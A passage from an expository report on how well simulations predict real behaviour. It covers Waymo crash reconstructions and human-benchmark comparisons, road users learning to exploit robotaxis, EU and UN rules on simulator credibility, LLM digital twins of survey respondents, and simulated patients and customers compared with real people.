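Waymo has also used simulation to support a claim about safety. *Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) reconstructs fatal crashes from 2008 to 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo offers rides. The company's post *Replaying real life* (2021) gives the number of crashes as 72. The researchers reran each crash with Waymo's software in place of one of the people involved. They ran two-vehicle crashes twice, once with the software replacing the driver who started the crash and once with it replacing the driver who had to respond. Safe Car News reports 91 simulations in total, 52 with the software as the initiator, which leaves 39 with it as the responder.

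In the role of the initiator, the software prevented every crash without any urgent manoeuvre. Scanlon and colleagues report that it prevented 82% of crashes, or about 32 of 39, when it was the responder. According to Waymo, the software avoided or reduced the severity of every crash except those in which another vehicle struck it from behind.

The design nearly guarantees the result for initiators, because people start fatal crashes by speeding, running red lights or driving drunk, and software that does none of these things removes the cause. The result for responders depends more on the other party, who in this kind of simulation stays on the reconstructed course whatever the replacement does. This is reasonable for a driver who runs a red light without looking, but less so for one who sees the danger and swerves, perhaps in the same direction as the Waymo car. The rear-end crashes have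 the same weakness as the replayed driver at the junction, since a real driver might have braked for a car that slowed earlier or more gently.

The sample is also limited to situations in which people crashed, so it can show crashes that the software would prevent but not new ones that it would cause in situations people usually handle well.

In a follow-up, Waymo's *Collision avoidance effectiveness*, researchers simulated the responder crashes with a model of a sober human driver who never looks away from the danger, leaving out the cars struck from behind. The modelled human avoided 62.5% of the crashes and Waymo's software avoided 75%. This is a more demanding comparison than one with the people who died, but it depends on the same assumption about the other party.

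Waymo has since driven enough on public roads for its crash rates to be compared with those of human drivers. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) did this for driverless Waymo cars and human drivers in the same areas in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, published in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. The Waymo cars had a 96% lower rate of injury crashes between vehicles at intersections (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). They also had significantly lower rates of injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, and did not have a significantly higher rate for any of the 11 crash types.

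These findings agree with the direction of the simulated result and include other road users' responses to the cars, but they do not confirm the 82%. American drivers kill roughly 1.3 people per 100 million miles, so they would be expected to cause fewer than one death over 56.7 million miles, which is too few to compare fatal crashes. Waymo employees wrote both the study and the reconstruction.

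Independent research has found more mixed results. *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024) matched reported crashes of automated vehicles from several companies with those of human-driven vehicles. Automated vehicles did better in most situations, but their odds of a crash were about five times higher at dawn and dusk and about twice as high when turning. The data included cars with driver assistance as well as driverless ones, and the crash reports did not include distances driven, so they cannot be used to calculate crash rates per mile. The 2025 comparison is therefore better evidence for Waymo's cars.

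### Pedestrians and drivers who learn

A low crash rate does not rule out that people have learned to take advantage of the cars. Adam Millard-Ball, an urban planning researcher, predicted that they would in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018). He treats a crossing as a game of chicken between a pedestrian and a car. Put simply, the pedestrian steps out if

b > p · h

where b is the benefit of not waiting, h is the harm of being hit, and p is the probability that the car does not stop. With human drivers, p is small but real, because some of them are drunk, distracted or unwilling to give way. If everyone knows that a self-driving car will stop, p is close to zero and even a small benefit is enough. Millard-Ball concluded that pedestrians would be able to cross with impunity, that city centres might suit walkers better as a result, and that delays might put people off self-driving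 cars.

The argument holds only if pedestrians know that a particular car will yield and the car has room to stop. *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara and colleagues, 2018) examines a single encounter in which each side can signal only by its position. The best strategy for both sides includes some chance of a collision. A car that removed this chance would give up its bargaining power, and Millard-Ball expects people to exploit that weakness.

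Field observations support parts of this. *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles* (Soni, Reddy and colleagues, 2022) reports a small test on a Dutch road in which drivers pulled out into smaller gaps in front of a car they believed to be automated than in front of an ordinary one. In San Francisco in 2023, activists discovered that a traffic cone on the bonnet immobilised a robotaxi, and spread the method on social media. In 2024, two men in the city stood in front of a Waymo car to harass the woman inside, and the car stayed where it was. The San Francisco incidents show that people find and use the cars' weaknesses, but not how often. The Dutch test covered only single sessions, so it does not show what drivers do after years of sharing a road with such cars.

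Crash figures would mostly not show road users adapting in this way, because the first harm is delay. To detect it, a developer would have to measure trip times, blocked cars and the gaps in traffic that other people accept, and simulate people whose choices change with experience.

None of the simulators described above models how road users change their behavior as they gain experience with a company's self-driving cars. In Waymo's competition, a simulated pedestrian has about one second of history and is simulated for eight more, so its behavior can't depend on whether the last three robotaxis stopped for it. The training recordings come from Waymo's own vehicles, so they include some reactions to those vehicles, but only as people behaved at the time. Simulated drivers trained by self-play learn from experience with copies of themselves, not with the car that a company is about to release.

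Developers can imitate adaptation by hand. Lu and colleagues built simulated road users with four adjustable settings, for safety, staying on the road, speed and acceleration, so a tester could raise the share of reckless ones and see how the car performs. The settings need checking, because in an early version 76% of the road users set to favour low speeds stopped moving. The final version kept 95% of real speeds at the same setting. It scored 0.7145 for realism, well below the leaders, and the tester still has to guess how bold people will become. No setting would produce the cone, since it is not a way of driving or walking.

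### Conditions for counting simulated tests

A manufacturer that wants to use simulated tests for approval in the European Union must first show that its simulator deserves trust. Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426, which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, sets out the assessment in Annex III. It covers the whole "virtual toolchain", meaning all the software used in the simulated tests, and examines five properties:

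- capability: what the toolchain can simulate, and the risks of relying on it
- accuracy: how well it reproduces the data it is meant to match
- correctness: whether its data and algorithms are sound
- usability: what training and experience its users need
- fitness for purpose: whether it suits the driving conditions and the system under assessment

The manufacturer has to document versions and data, check the code, test how sensitive the results are to the inputs, compare simulated tests with physical ones and estimate the remaining uncertainty. These checks cover much more than a realism score does, and they apply to the models of the vehicle and its sensors as well as those of the surroundings. Standards for simulation in medicine and spaceflight follow a similar pattern.

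Comparing a simulation with physical tests gives the strongest evidence where those tests are repeatable, as with braking distances or sensor range. The evidence is weaker for other people's behaviour, because the other road users on a test track are usually dummies and cars on programmed paths, which don't react to the car being tested. A simulation toolchain could therefore match every track test closely and still contain simulated drivers who respond unrealistically to an unfamiliar car.

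Global rules are close but not yet in force. On 24 June 2026 the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted what Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes as the first international regulation for fully driverless systems. The regulation requires a safety management system and a safety case, which is a documented argument that the driverless system poses no unreasonable risk. The methods of proof include simulation, track testing and driving on real roads, and the framework requires these methods to be credible, according to S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems*.

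The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft, provisionally numbered Regulation 185, on 30 July. It will count as adopted six months later, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the parties to the underlying agreement object. It will not apply in countries that object or choose not to begin applying it on that date. The framework also provides for monitoring after release, when manufacturers could first observe how pedestrians and drivers adjust to their cars.

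## Simulated copies of real individuals in surveys and experiments

Some researchers have built copies of particular people, rather than simulating drivers and pedestrians in general. They give a language model a person's answers to an interview or questionnaire and tell it to reply as that person would. They call such a copy a generative agent or a digital twin. Researchers can test a copy unusually directly by putting the same question to it and to the person. The refund shop could build copies of its own customers, but they would be useful only if they responded as the customers would in situations the customers have not yet faced.

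### Two hours of interview and the 85% figure

In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) used an AI interviewer to interview 1,052 American adults for two hours each. The interviewer followed a sociologists' script that ran from participants' life stories to their views on race and policing, and added its own follow-up questions. The participants then answered the core questions of the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of American attitudes, took a personality test, played five economic games for real money and took part in five published experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. To create each copy, the researchers put the person's whole interview transcript into a language model's instructions and told the model to imitate that person.

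On the GSS, the copies chose the same answer as their originals 68.85% of the time. The participants chose the same answer as before 81.25% of the time. The reported 85% is the first number divided by the second:

normalized accuracy = 68.85 / 81.25 ≈ 0.85

Suppose a woman answers 100 questions and gives the same answer to 80 of them when asked again two weeks later. Her simulated copy matches 68 of her original answers. The copy's normalized accuracy is 68 / 80 = 0.85, but it got 32 of the 100 answers wrong.

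The division makes sense because nobody can fully predict answers that the person would not repeat. But a copy's accuracy can exceed the person's own consistency. If the woman says yes to a yes-or-no question 80% of the time, independently on each occasion, her two answers agree in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases. A copy that always says yes matches her in 80%, for a normalized accuracy of about 1.18.

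The normalized accuracy of 0.85 compares with 0.71 for copies that knew only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology. The team reran the simulations with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, for a revised version of the paper, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024, revised 2026). They removed 27 survey questions that were too similar to interview questions, so the percentages differ slightly from the earlier ones.

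| Source of the predicted answers | GSS answers matched | Divided by people's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most common answer | 59.3% | 0.75 |
| Copies with demographic facts only | 60.4% | 0.76 |
| Copies with the interview | 69.4% | 0.87 |
| Copies with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 |
| Smaller model trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% | 0.95 |
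| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% | 1.00 |

Someone who always guessed the most popular answer would score 0.75 without knowing anything about the participant. A more informative measure is how much of the gap between the demographic copies and the participants' own consistency the interview closes, which is (69.4 − 60.4) / (79.5 − 60.4), or 47%. Adding the other survey answers raises this to 65%.

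The interviews contained the answer to about one survey question in ten and grounds for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. The method therefore depends on how closely the interview relates to the later questions. Park and colleagues advise against collecting interviews that have little in common with those questions, such as an interview on fashion for a study of fitness. A life story might likewise be little help in predicting how a customer treats a refund agent.

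The economic games are a closer comparison for the shop, because participants had money at stake. The interviews did not make the copies more accurate in these games. On a scale from 0 to 1, their predictions were off by 0.27 to 0.29 on average, whatever information they had. Predicting the average choice for everybody gave an error of 0.28, and people's own choices differed by 0.21 between the two sessions. The copies also tended to choose the most profitable option more than the participants did. A later section covers language models in strategic games. Three of the paper's authors, including Park, co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behaviour, after the data were collected but before the paper was revised.

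### Digital twins in 19 new studies

The GSS and the five experiments were already public, so a model's training data might have included information about the results. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities*, reduced this problem by including unpublished and newly designed studies. They built twins of 1,784 Americans, each from the person's answers to about 500 questions on personality, reasoning, money and other matters. They then ran 19 preregistered studies on both the people and their twins, measuring 164 outcomes such as willingness to share an article or to apply for a job.

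Peng and colleagues measured accuracy as 1 minus the distance between the twin's answer and the person's, expressed as a fraction of the scale's range. If a person chooses 6 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin chooses 4, the accuracy is 1 − 2/6 = 0.67. The twins averaged 0.748. This measure is lenient, because a twin that always chose the midpoint would score 0.75 if people's answers were spread evenly along the scale.

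InternetUA's *Цифрові двійники ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the study, gives scores that confirm the personal data added little. A model given only 14 demographic facts scored 0.746, a model given no personal information scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629.

Correlation measures whether people who give higher answers than others have twins that do so too. The average correlation was 0.197 for the full twins and 0.145 for twins given only demographic facts. Squaring 0.197 gives about 0.04, so the full twins' answers accounted for roughly 4% of the variation between people on a typical question. Olivier Toubia, one of the researchers, compared the strength of this correlation to that between height and intelligence.

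Accuracy can barely change while correlation rises sharply. On one question about lack of control, the personal data raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555 but accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907. Park and colleagues reported much higher correlations in 2024, but Peng and colleagues point out that those were calculated across questions for each person. A copy can do well on that measure by knowing which statements most people agree or disagree with. The twins do have one practical advantage, because a standard machine-learning method would have needed real answers from about 180 participants in each new study to match their correlation.

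*Science Advances* published the mega-study in September 2026. Gupta's *AI agents aren't ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (2026), a *Science News* article from the same month, appears to describe this study, so it does not count as a second test.

Another project, HugAgent, comes closer to what a test bed needs because it examined how people's views respond to new circumstances. According to 虎嗅网's *麻省理工等提出HugAgent* (2026), a Chinese news report, researchers at MIT and elsewhere interviewed 54 people about subjects such as universal health care and public surveillance. The best accuracy was 77.56% for inferring a person's current beliefs and 68.61% for predicting their answers to new hypothetical situations. The participants themselves were 85.66% consistent after two weeks. More rounds of interviewing did not reliably help, and one model's accuracy on new situations fell from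 61.79% to 58.96%.

On health care, GPT-4o was only 49.36% accurate at predicting whether a person's view would change, but when it judged that the view would change, it usually got the direction right (88.89%). This is a problem of response fidelity. The shop may learn from an interview that a customer dislikes strict rules, but still not know how strict the agent must be before she leaves. With 54 participants, the project is too small to show how such errors vary between groups.

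### Lost variety and flattened groups

Copies that predict individuals poorly could still be useful in a test bed if, as a population, they varied as real people do. In the mega-study, however, the twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Park and colleagues found that answers from copies given demographic facts had a standard deviation 0.70 times that of real people's answers. Adding interviews and survey answers raised the ratio to 0.87.

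This loss matters most for unusual people. Suppose customers' persistence after a refusal follows a bell curve, and only those more than two standard deviations above the average, about 2.3% of real customers, keep trying until they hit on the empty-parcel story. In a simulated population with the same average and 0.70 of the spread, the same persistence is almost 2.9 standard deviations above the average, and only about 0.2% of customers reach it. The simulation would have to be about ten times as large to contain as many of these customers, and a developer who did not know its spread was too narrow would greatly underestimate how common they are. With 0.87 of the spread, about 1.1% of simulated customers would be this persistent.

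Simulated members of a social group are also too alike. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2025) found that models told to answer as members of a group gave less varied answers than real members did. The models' answers could also be closer to how outsiders picture the group than to how members describe themselves. *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*, a Scimex press release on the mega-study, describes the same tendency in twins given extensive personal data. A woman's twin, for example, leaned towards answering as an average woman instead of that particular woman.

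Park and colleagues measured several forms of this flattening. The average correlation between an attitude and political ideology was 0.26 among real participants and 0.57 among copies given demographic facts, so a simulated conservative held conservative views on more subjects than a real one does. These copies agreed with a copy that had no personal information 75% of the time, but with the actual person only 61% of the time. Copies given interviews and survey answers agreed with the no-information copy 64% of the time and with the actual person 73% of the time. The average correlation between their attitudes and ideology was 0.38, still above that of real participants. Collecting the interviews and survey answers takes hours of each participant's time.

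Flattening can hide unfair treatment. If the shop tests its agent on 100 simulated pensioners who all behave like the average pensioner, it learns little about pensioners who complain in dialect or know consumer law better than the agent. The mega-study's twins were also more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes, so the shop would learn less about poorer and less educated customers, who may have the most trouble with the agent.

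Training is a likely cause. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* reports on Psych-201, which contains about 26 million responses from roughly 208,000 participants in behavioural experiments. Across three families of models, versions trained only to predict text predicted these responses better than versions trained further as assistants, and the gap grew with each generation. This supports the suspicion that instruction tuning makes models less like people, which was raised about the polite characters in the simulated town. Park and colleagues also found that GPT-4o's demographic copies lost little variety, while those of the newer Claude Opus 5.5 lost markedly more. A developer therefore cannot assume that a more capable model gives a more realistic population.

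The twins were also more accepting of algorithms in hiring and of targeted advertising than people were, according to InternetUA. In a test of an AI refund agent, simulated customers with this bias may accept decisions that real customers would dispute.

### Predicting the average effect of a change

Developers often need to know the average effect of a change, which can be easier to predict than any one person's answer. Errors about individuals partly cancel in an average, and an error that affects both groups in an experiment equally drops out when the groups are compared. Suppose the shop has two wordings for a refusal. Real customers accept the first 60% of the time and the second 66%, while simulated customers accept them 75% and 95% of the time. The simulation identifies the better wording but predicts a gain of 20 percentage points when the real gain is 6.

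*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024) tested such forecasts by having GPT-4 simulate American respondents in 70 preregistered survey experiments and comparing the simulated effects with the real ones. The correlation was about 0.85, but the model overestimated the size of the effects, according to *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026).

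A model might forecast an experiment well because its training data included the results. Hewitt and colleagues therefore looked separately at unpublished studies, which could not have been in the training data. The correlation for those studies was 0.90, so recall of published results does not explain the accuracy. The model may still have learned from similar experiments, which would help it more with ordinary survey questions than with people's reactions to an unfamiliar kind of AI agent. Recall may matter more for famous experiments. InternetUA reports that the mega-study's twins reproduced people's irrational choices only when the task came from a classic study in the training data.

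Forecasts were less accurate in a broader collection. Hullman and colleagues describe Cui, Li and Zhou's replication of 156 psychology and management studies, in which the correlation was about 0.5. The models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant among people. Some of those effects may be real but missed in a small human sample. Even so, a shop that tested ten useless wordings on simulated customers could find several apparent improvements.

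The five experiments of Park and colleagues show the same pattern. The effect sizes from copies given interviews and survey answers correlated at 0.92 with those among participants, but were too large by a median factor of 4.9. For copies given only demographic facts, the factor was 8.2. Anyone who used these effect sizes to plan an experiment with real people would recruit too few participants, because the number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size. An effect overstated 4.9 times leads to a sample about 24 times too small.

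*Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) introduces HumanStudy-Bench, which scores these two kinds of agreement separately. The benchmark reconstructs 12 published studies, including well-known experiments on framing, trust and first impressions, and covers 45 hypotheses that later human studies support. Ten models each simulated 6,588 participants in four ways, ranging from no instructions about the person to a detailed life story.

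The Probability Alignment Score concerns whether an effect exists. In its simplest form it is

PAS = π_h · π_a + (1 − π_h)(1 − π_a)

where π_h is the probability that the effect exists given the human data, and π_a the same probability given the simulated data. If π_h is 0.95 and π_a is 0.90, the score is 0.86. If π_a is only 0.10, the score is 0.14. A version with three outcomes also separates positive from negative effects, so a strong effect in the wrong direction scores low.

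The Effect Consistency Score takes the size of effects into account. It equals 1 − MSE/V, where MSE is the mean squared difference between the simulated and human effects, and V is what MSE would be if the two were uncorrelated. Suppose three human effects are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and the simulated ones are 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2. The correlation is perfect, but MSE is 0.42 and V is about 0.473, so the score is only 0.11.

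The models' average scores for existence ranged from 0.36 to 0.59, so even the best combination of model and instructions reached the human conclusion on only about six tests in ten. For size, no score exceeded 0.29. Compared with no instructions, life stories raised the existence score for seven of the ten models and lowered it for the other three. Most of the models were small or inexpensive, such as GPT-5 Nano and Claude Haiku 4.5, so stronger ones might do better. But textbooks describe many of these experiments at length, which should have made them easier to reproduce than customers' reactions to a new product.

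Hullman and colleagues argue that a simulation's agreement with human results in one set of experiments does not guarantee agreement in the next. They recommend using simulations without human data only for exploration, such as choosing which ideas to test on people. Statistical correction with human data, which a later section covers, can support stronger conclusions.

### 8.3 billion personas

Most of these studies simulated between one and a few thousand people. *MatrAIx* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2026) offers 8.3 billion personas, about as many as there are people in the world, for testing AI systems and digital products. Each persona is a list of values on up to 1,290 dimensions, such as age, English proficiency and willingness to take risks. For the synthetic personas, a program draws the values from a network of probabilities that keeps related traits consistent, so that a persona whose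 first language is English does not also speak no English. Other personas come from real material, including Wikipedia biographies, Amazon reviews and GSS answers. The researchers released about a million personas and ran 18,189 trials on eight tasks.

A language model acts out a persona while it fills in a survey, talks to a chatbot or uses a website or app. To check whether the models followed their personas, Li and colleagues ran 400 trials on ten behavioural traits. In 366 of them (91.5%), the simulated user showed the trait when it should and not otherwise.

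This comparison tests instruction-following, because no real person took part in it. Suppose the shop instructs a simulated customer to be persistent, and it challenges a refusal in 91.5% of trials. Real customers who describe themselves as persistent might challenge a refusal only 40% of the time, because they are busy or the sum is small. The simulation would then predict more than twice as many challenges as the shop will receive, and following the persona more closely would make the forecast worse. The 91.5% also does not measure what share of customers is persistent, or how persistence combines with the other traits in a profile.

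Nor does the number of personas make an estimate accurate. If simulated answers have a bias b, the expected squared error of an average from N simulated people is

error² = b² + s² / N

where s is their standard deviation. More people shrink the second term and leave b² unchanged. In the mega-study, the twins' average answer differed from the human average by 0.352 human standard deviations (σ). Even with 8.3 billion such twins, the squared error would stay near 0.352² ≈ 0.12σ². A random sample of n real people has a squared error of σ²/n, so about eight of them would do as well. Peng and colleagues round the figure to ten.

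A very large simulated sample can be more misleading than a small one because it makes a biased average look precise. With a million simulated customers, the usual margin of error would be about 0.002 standard deviations, but the average might be off by 0.35. The personas also share errors. Three language models played all the simulated users in MatrAIx's main trials, so a model's bias toward trusting technology too much can affect every persona it plays.

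Li and colleagues acknowledge that plausible answers do not show that a simulator behaves like a person, and that models may make members of a group too alike or ignore parts of a persona. They argue that an imperfect but diverse population can still expose rare problems before release. This use is reasonable because developers can check each problem they find. If a simulated customer with basic English gets the refund agent stuck in a loop, developers can repeat the conversation and fix the fault without knowing how many real customers speak basic English.

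## Simulated patients and customers compared with real people

Digital twins answer questions that a researcher wrote in advance, but most AI agents hold conversations, in which each message depends on the one before. To test whether a simulated conversation partner behaves like a real one, researchers can replace it with a person and keep the AI system and the task the same, so that any change in the outcome comes from the swap. Researchers have done this for medical advice, customer service and online shopping.

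### A medical trial with 1,298 people

In a University of Oxford trial, Bean, Payne and colleagues tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about symptoms (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, *Nature Medicine*, 2026). Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and revised them until they agreed on the best course of action in each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the agreed answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache, which could mean bleeding around the brain.

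The 1,298 participants, all living in the UK, had to imagine that they were the patient, choose a course of action and name the conditions they had considered. Bean and colleagues randomly assigned them to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (a model that searches the internet before it answers) or a control group. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and the National Health Service website. Each group completed 600 scenarios.

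When given the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. Compared with these people, the control group did no worse at choosing the right action and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

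The conversations broke down at two points. Although the models almost always recognised a relevant condition when they had the full scenario, they mentioned one in only about 69% of their conversations with people. Participants then left many of the correct suggestions out of their final answers. The whole loss can be written as a product:

0.95 × 0.72 × 0.50 ≈ 0.34

Here 0.95 is the models' success rate with the full scenario, 0.72 is the fraction of that success left when people described the symptoms, and 0.50 is the fraction left when people chose an answer. The split is approximate because some participants may have named a condition that the chatbot never mentioned.

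The researchers read 30 of the conversations to see why the first loss occurred. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out important information, and only 7 of these participants supplied more later. One person with the gallstones scenario did not say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Two people described the cinema headache to GPT-4o in very similar words, and it told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency in the model, but only the second person had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, a classic warning sign of bleeding around the brain, though GPT-4o could have asked the first person about this.

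The second loss occurred because participants struggled to tell good suggestions from bad ones. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

### The simulated patients

Bean and colleagues then replaced the participants with GPT-4o. Using instructions adapted from an established method for testing medical chatbots, they told it that it was a patient without medical knowledge who had to assess its own symptoms with the help of an AI model. They also told it to use plain language, keep its messages short and not invent symptoms. They ran each scenario ten times with each of the three chatbots, for a total of 300 conversations.

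| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients with the chatbots | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Real people with the chatbots | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The simulated patients were a better guide than the chatbots' scores alone because they reproduced up to 57% of the fall in named conditions (34.2 of at least 60.4 percentage points), but they reproduced none of the fall in correct actions. A developer who relied on them would still have expected the chatbots to help people much more than they did.

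The simulated patients also varied far too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and chatbot, either all ten chose the right action or none did. Even if each patient had a 90% chance of choosing correctly, all ten would do so only about 35% of the time (0.9 to the tenth power), so the simulated patients must have made almost the same decision in every run. This is unsurprising, since one model read the same text with the same instructions each time, and nothing in those instructions told it to overlook a symptom or doubt good advice.

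The researchers also checked whether the scenarios that were hard for simulated patients were hard for people, by fitting a straight line that predicts people's accuracy in a scenario from the simulated patients' accuracy. A slope of 1 means that people score ten points higher wherever simulated patients do, and a slope of 0 means that the simulated score doesn't help predict people's score. For the course of action, the slopes were 0.33 for GPT-4o, 0.31 for Llama 3 and 0.20 for Command R+. For the conditions, they were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01.

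All-or-nothing simulated scores flatten the line relating people's accuracy to simulated accuracy. If simulated accuracy jumps from 0% to 100% between two scenarios while people's accuracy rises from 30% to 60%, the slope is only 0.3, even though the simulation ranked the scenarios correctly. This may explain part of the weak result for actions, but not the slopes at or below zero for conditions. Each line has only ten points and a wide margin of error (±0.34 for GPT-4o's conditions), so the trial cannot rule out a modest relationship. The simulations also used only one set of instructions for the patient and were added after the plan for the main trial was registered.

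### Customers on τ-bench

The main customer service comparisons use τ-bench, the benchmark from the first section, which has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. In one retail task, the customer wants to return an air purifier that doesn't work well. The agent has to identify the customer, find the order, check that the policy allows the return, agree on a refund method and record the return in the database. An agent that returns the wrong item fails the benchmark's database check, even if the customer is satisfied.

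For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had 451 American adults play customers in 165 tasks, following each customer's instructions and typing to the agent, GPT-5.2. They collected three of these conversations per task, then had 31 language models play the same customers with the same agent.

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models as simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable one. Its failure rate was therefore 36.4% with people and 22.2% with that simulator, so about two in five of the failures with real people would not appear in a test using that simulator. The section on safety claims uses these figures to bound a claim. The Carnegie Mellon researchers describe such simulators as an "easy mode" for the agent.

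In the air purifier task, for example, the person typed only a name and postcode when asked, did not know which order it was, and needed eight turns. GPT-4o gave the same facts in complete sentences, confirmed what it wanted, and finished in three. In an airline task where the agent opened the wrong booking, the person replied curtly and twice repeated that it was the wrong reservation. GPT-4o apologised and suggested going ahead with adding three bags. The researchers chose these examples to illustrate the difference, but the averages show the same pattern.

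| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o as customer | Agreement (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% | 6.7 |
| Contain a polite word | 15.3% | 49.0% | 47.6 |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% | 66.7 |
| Propose a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% | 61.1 |

An over-cooperative simulated customer, who explains everything at once and politely tries something else after a refusal, will seldom reveal two problems at the refund shop. Honest customers who explain themselves badly may not get a refund they are owed, and dishonest customers who keep pressing may get one they are not owed.

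### The User-Sim Index

The agreement figures in the table are Sørensen–Dice coefficients, the building blocks of the User-Sim Index with which the Carnegie Mellon researchers compare simulators. For a measure with the value M among simulated customers and H among people, the coefficient is

Dice = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

For polite messages, the coefficient is 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3) = 47.6. It is 100 when the two values are equal and 0 when only one of them is zero.

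The researchers average such coefficients within each of their four kinds of behaviour: style (D1), information (D2), clarification (D3) and reaction to errors (D4). Two further parts concern results. ECE, the expected calibration error, measures how far the agent's success rate with simulated customers differs from its rate with people. To calculate it, the researchers sort the tasks into five groups by difficulty and average the absolute gaps, giving more weight to groups with more tasks. Eval measures how closely a model's ratings of the conversations match people's ratings. The index is the mean of the six parts:

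USI = [D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 × (1 − ECE) + Eval] / 6

GPT-4o's average score is (31.5 + 84.4 + 74.6 + 72.4 + 90.4 + 73.7) / 6 = 71.2. The researchers also compared groups of people with one another, which shows how high a perfect simulator could reasonably score.

| Simulated customer | Style | Information | Clarification | Reaction to errors | Outcomes | Ratings | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
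| Other people | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 91.9 | 97.4 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (highest index) | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 88.1 | 74.3 | 76.0 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 90.4 | 73.7 | 71.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.1 | 67.1 | 48.9 | 45.3 | 89.9 | 75.1 | 61.7 |
| UserLM-8B (trained to imitate users) | 30.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 80.0 | 86.0 | 67.4 | 62.0 |

Outside the GPT family, more capable models were not reliably better at simulating customers. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older and smaller model than Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 74.7. This agrees with the finding that training a model as an assistant makes it worse at imitating people.

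A simulator can also score well on one part of the index and poorly on another. GPT-4o's score for outcomes is close to the score for other people, but its style is far from theirs. A developer who only wants to know the agent's success rate should therefore look at the outcomes column, and one who wants to find where conversations go wrong should look at the behaviour. The index can't replace either, because it gives a misplaced "please" about as much weight as a wrong success rate.

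It also compares only averages, so a population in which every customer is polite in 15% of messages gets the same politeness score as one in which 15% of customers are always polite and the rest never are. The word lists are crude too. The measure of the fourth behaviour counts words of frustration or blame anywhere in a conversation, whether or not the agent had just made a mistake, so it is weak evidence about how customers react to errors.

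Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, tested whether measures of this kind can detect a bad simulator. They took real sessions in which people worked with AI agents to make things such as web apps and games, and had a language model stand in for each person. They then deliberately introduced ten faults, such as having the simulated user pursue a different goal, ignore requirements or approve broken work. Three earlier sets of measures, not including the User-Sim Index, each detected only five or six of the faults. Their combined scores were even higher for simulated users who approved broken work than for normal ones.

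Zhou and colleagues also tried to use measures from the Carnegie Mellon study to screen out simulated users who favoured one agent. When they set the cutoff so that 5% of the faulty groups passed, only 10% of the normal groups passed. Their own measures detected all ten faults, but they designed them after seeing the earlier ones fail, so success on faults chosen by someone else would be stronger evidence.

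For the ratings part of the index, people rated the agent after each conversation on things like efficiency and whether they would use it again. GPT-5.1, given the same survey, rated overall performance higher than people did by 18% of the scale. People also disagreed with the database check. They judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. For a refund agent, the check may be right when the customer disagrees, because a customer who receives a refund against the rules has reason to be satisfied. But an agent also passes the check if it handles the request correctly and still drives the customer away.

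### Attempts to repair the simulator

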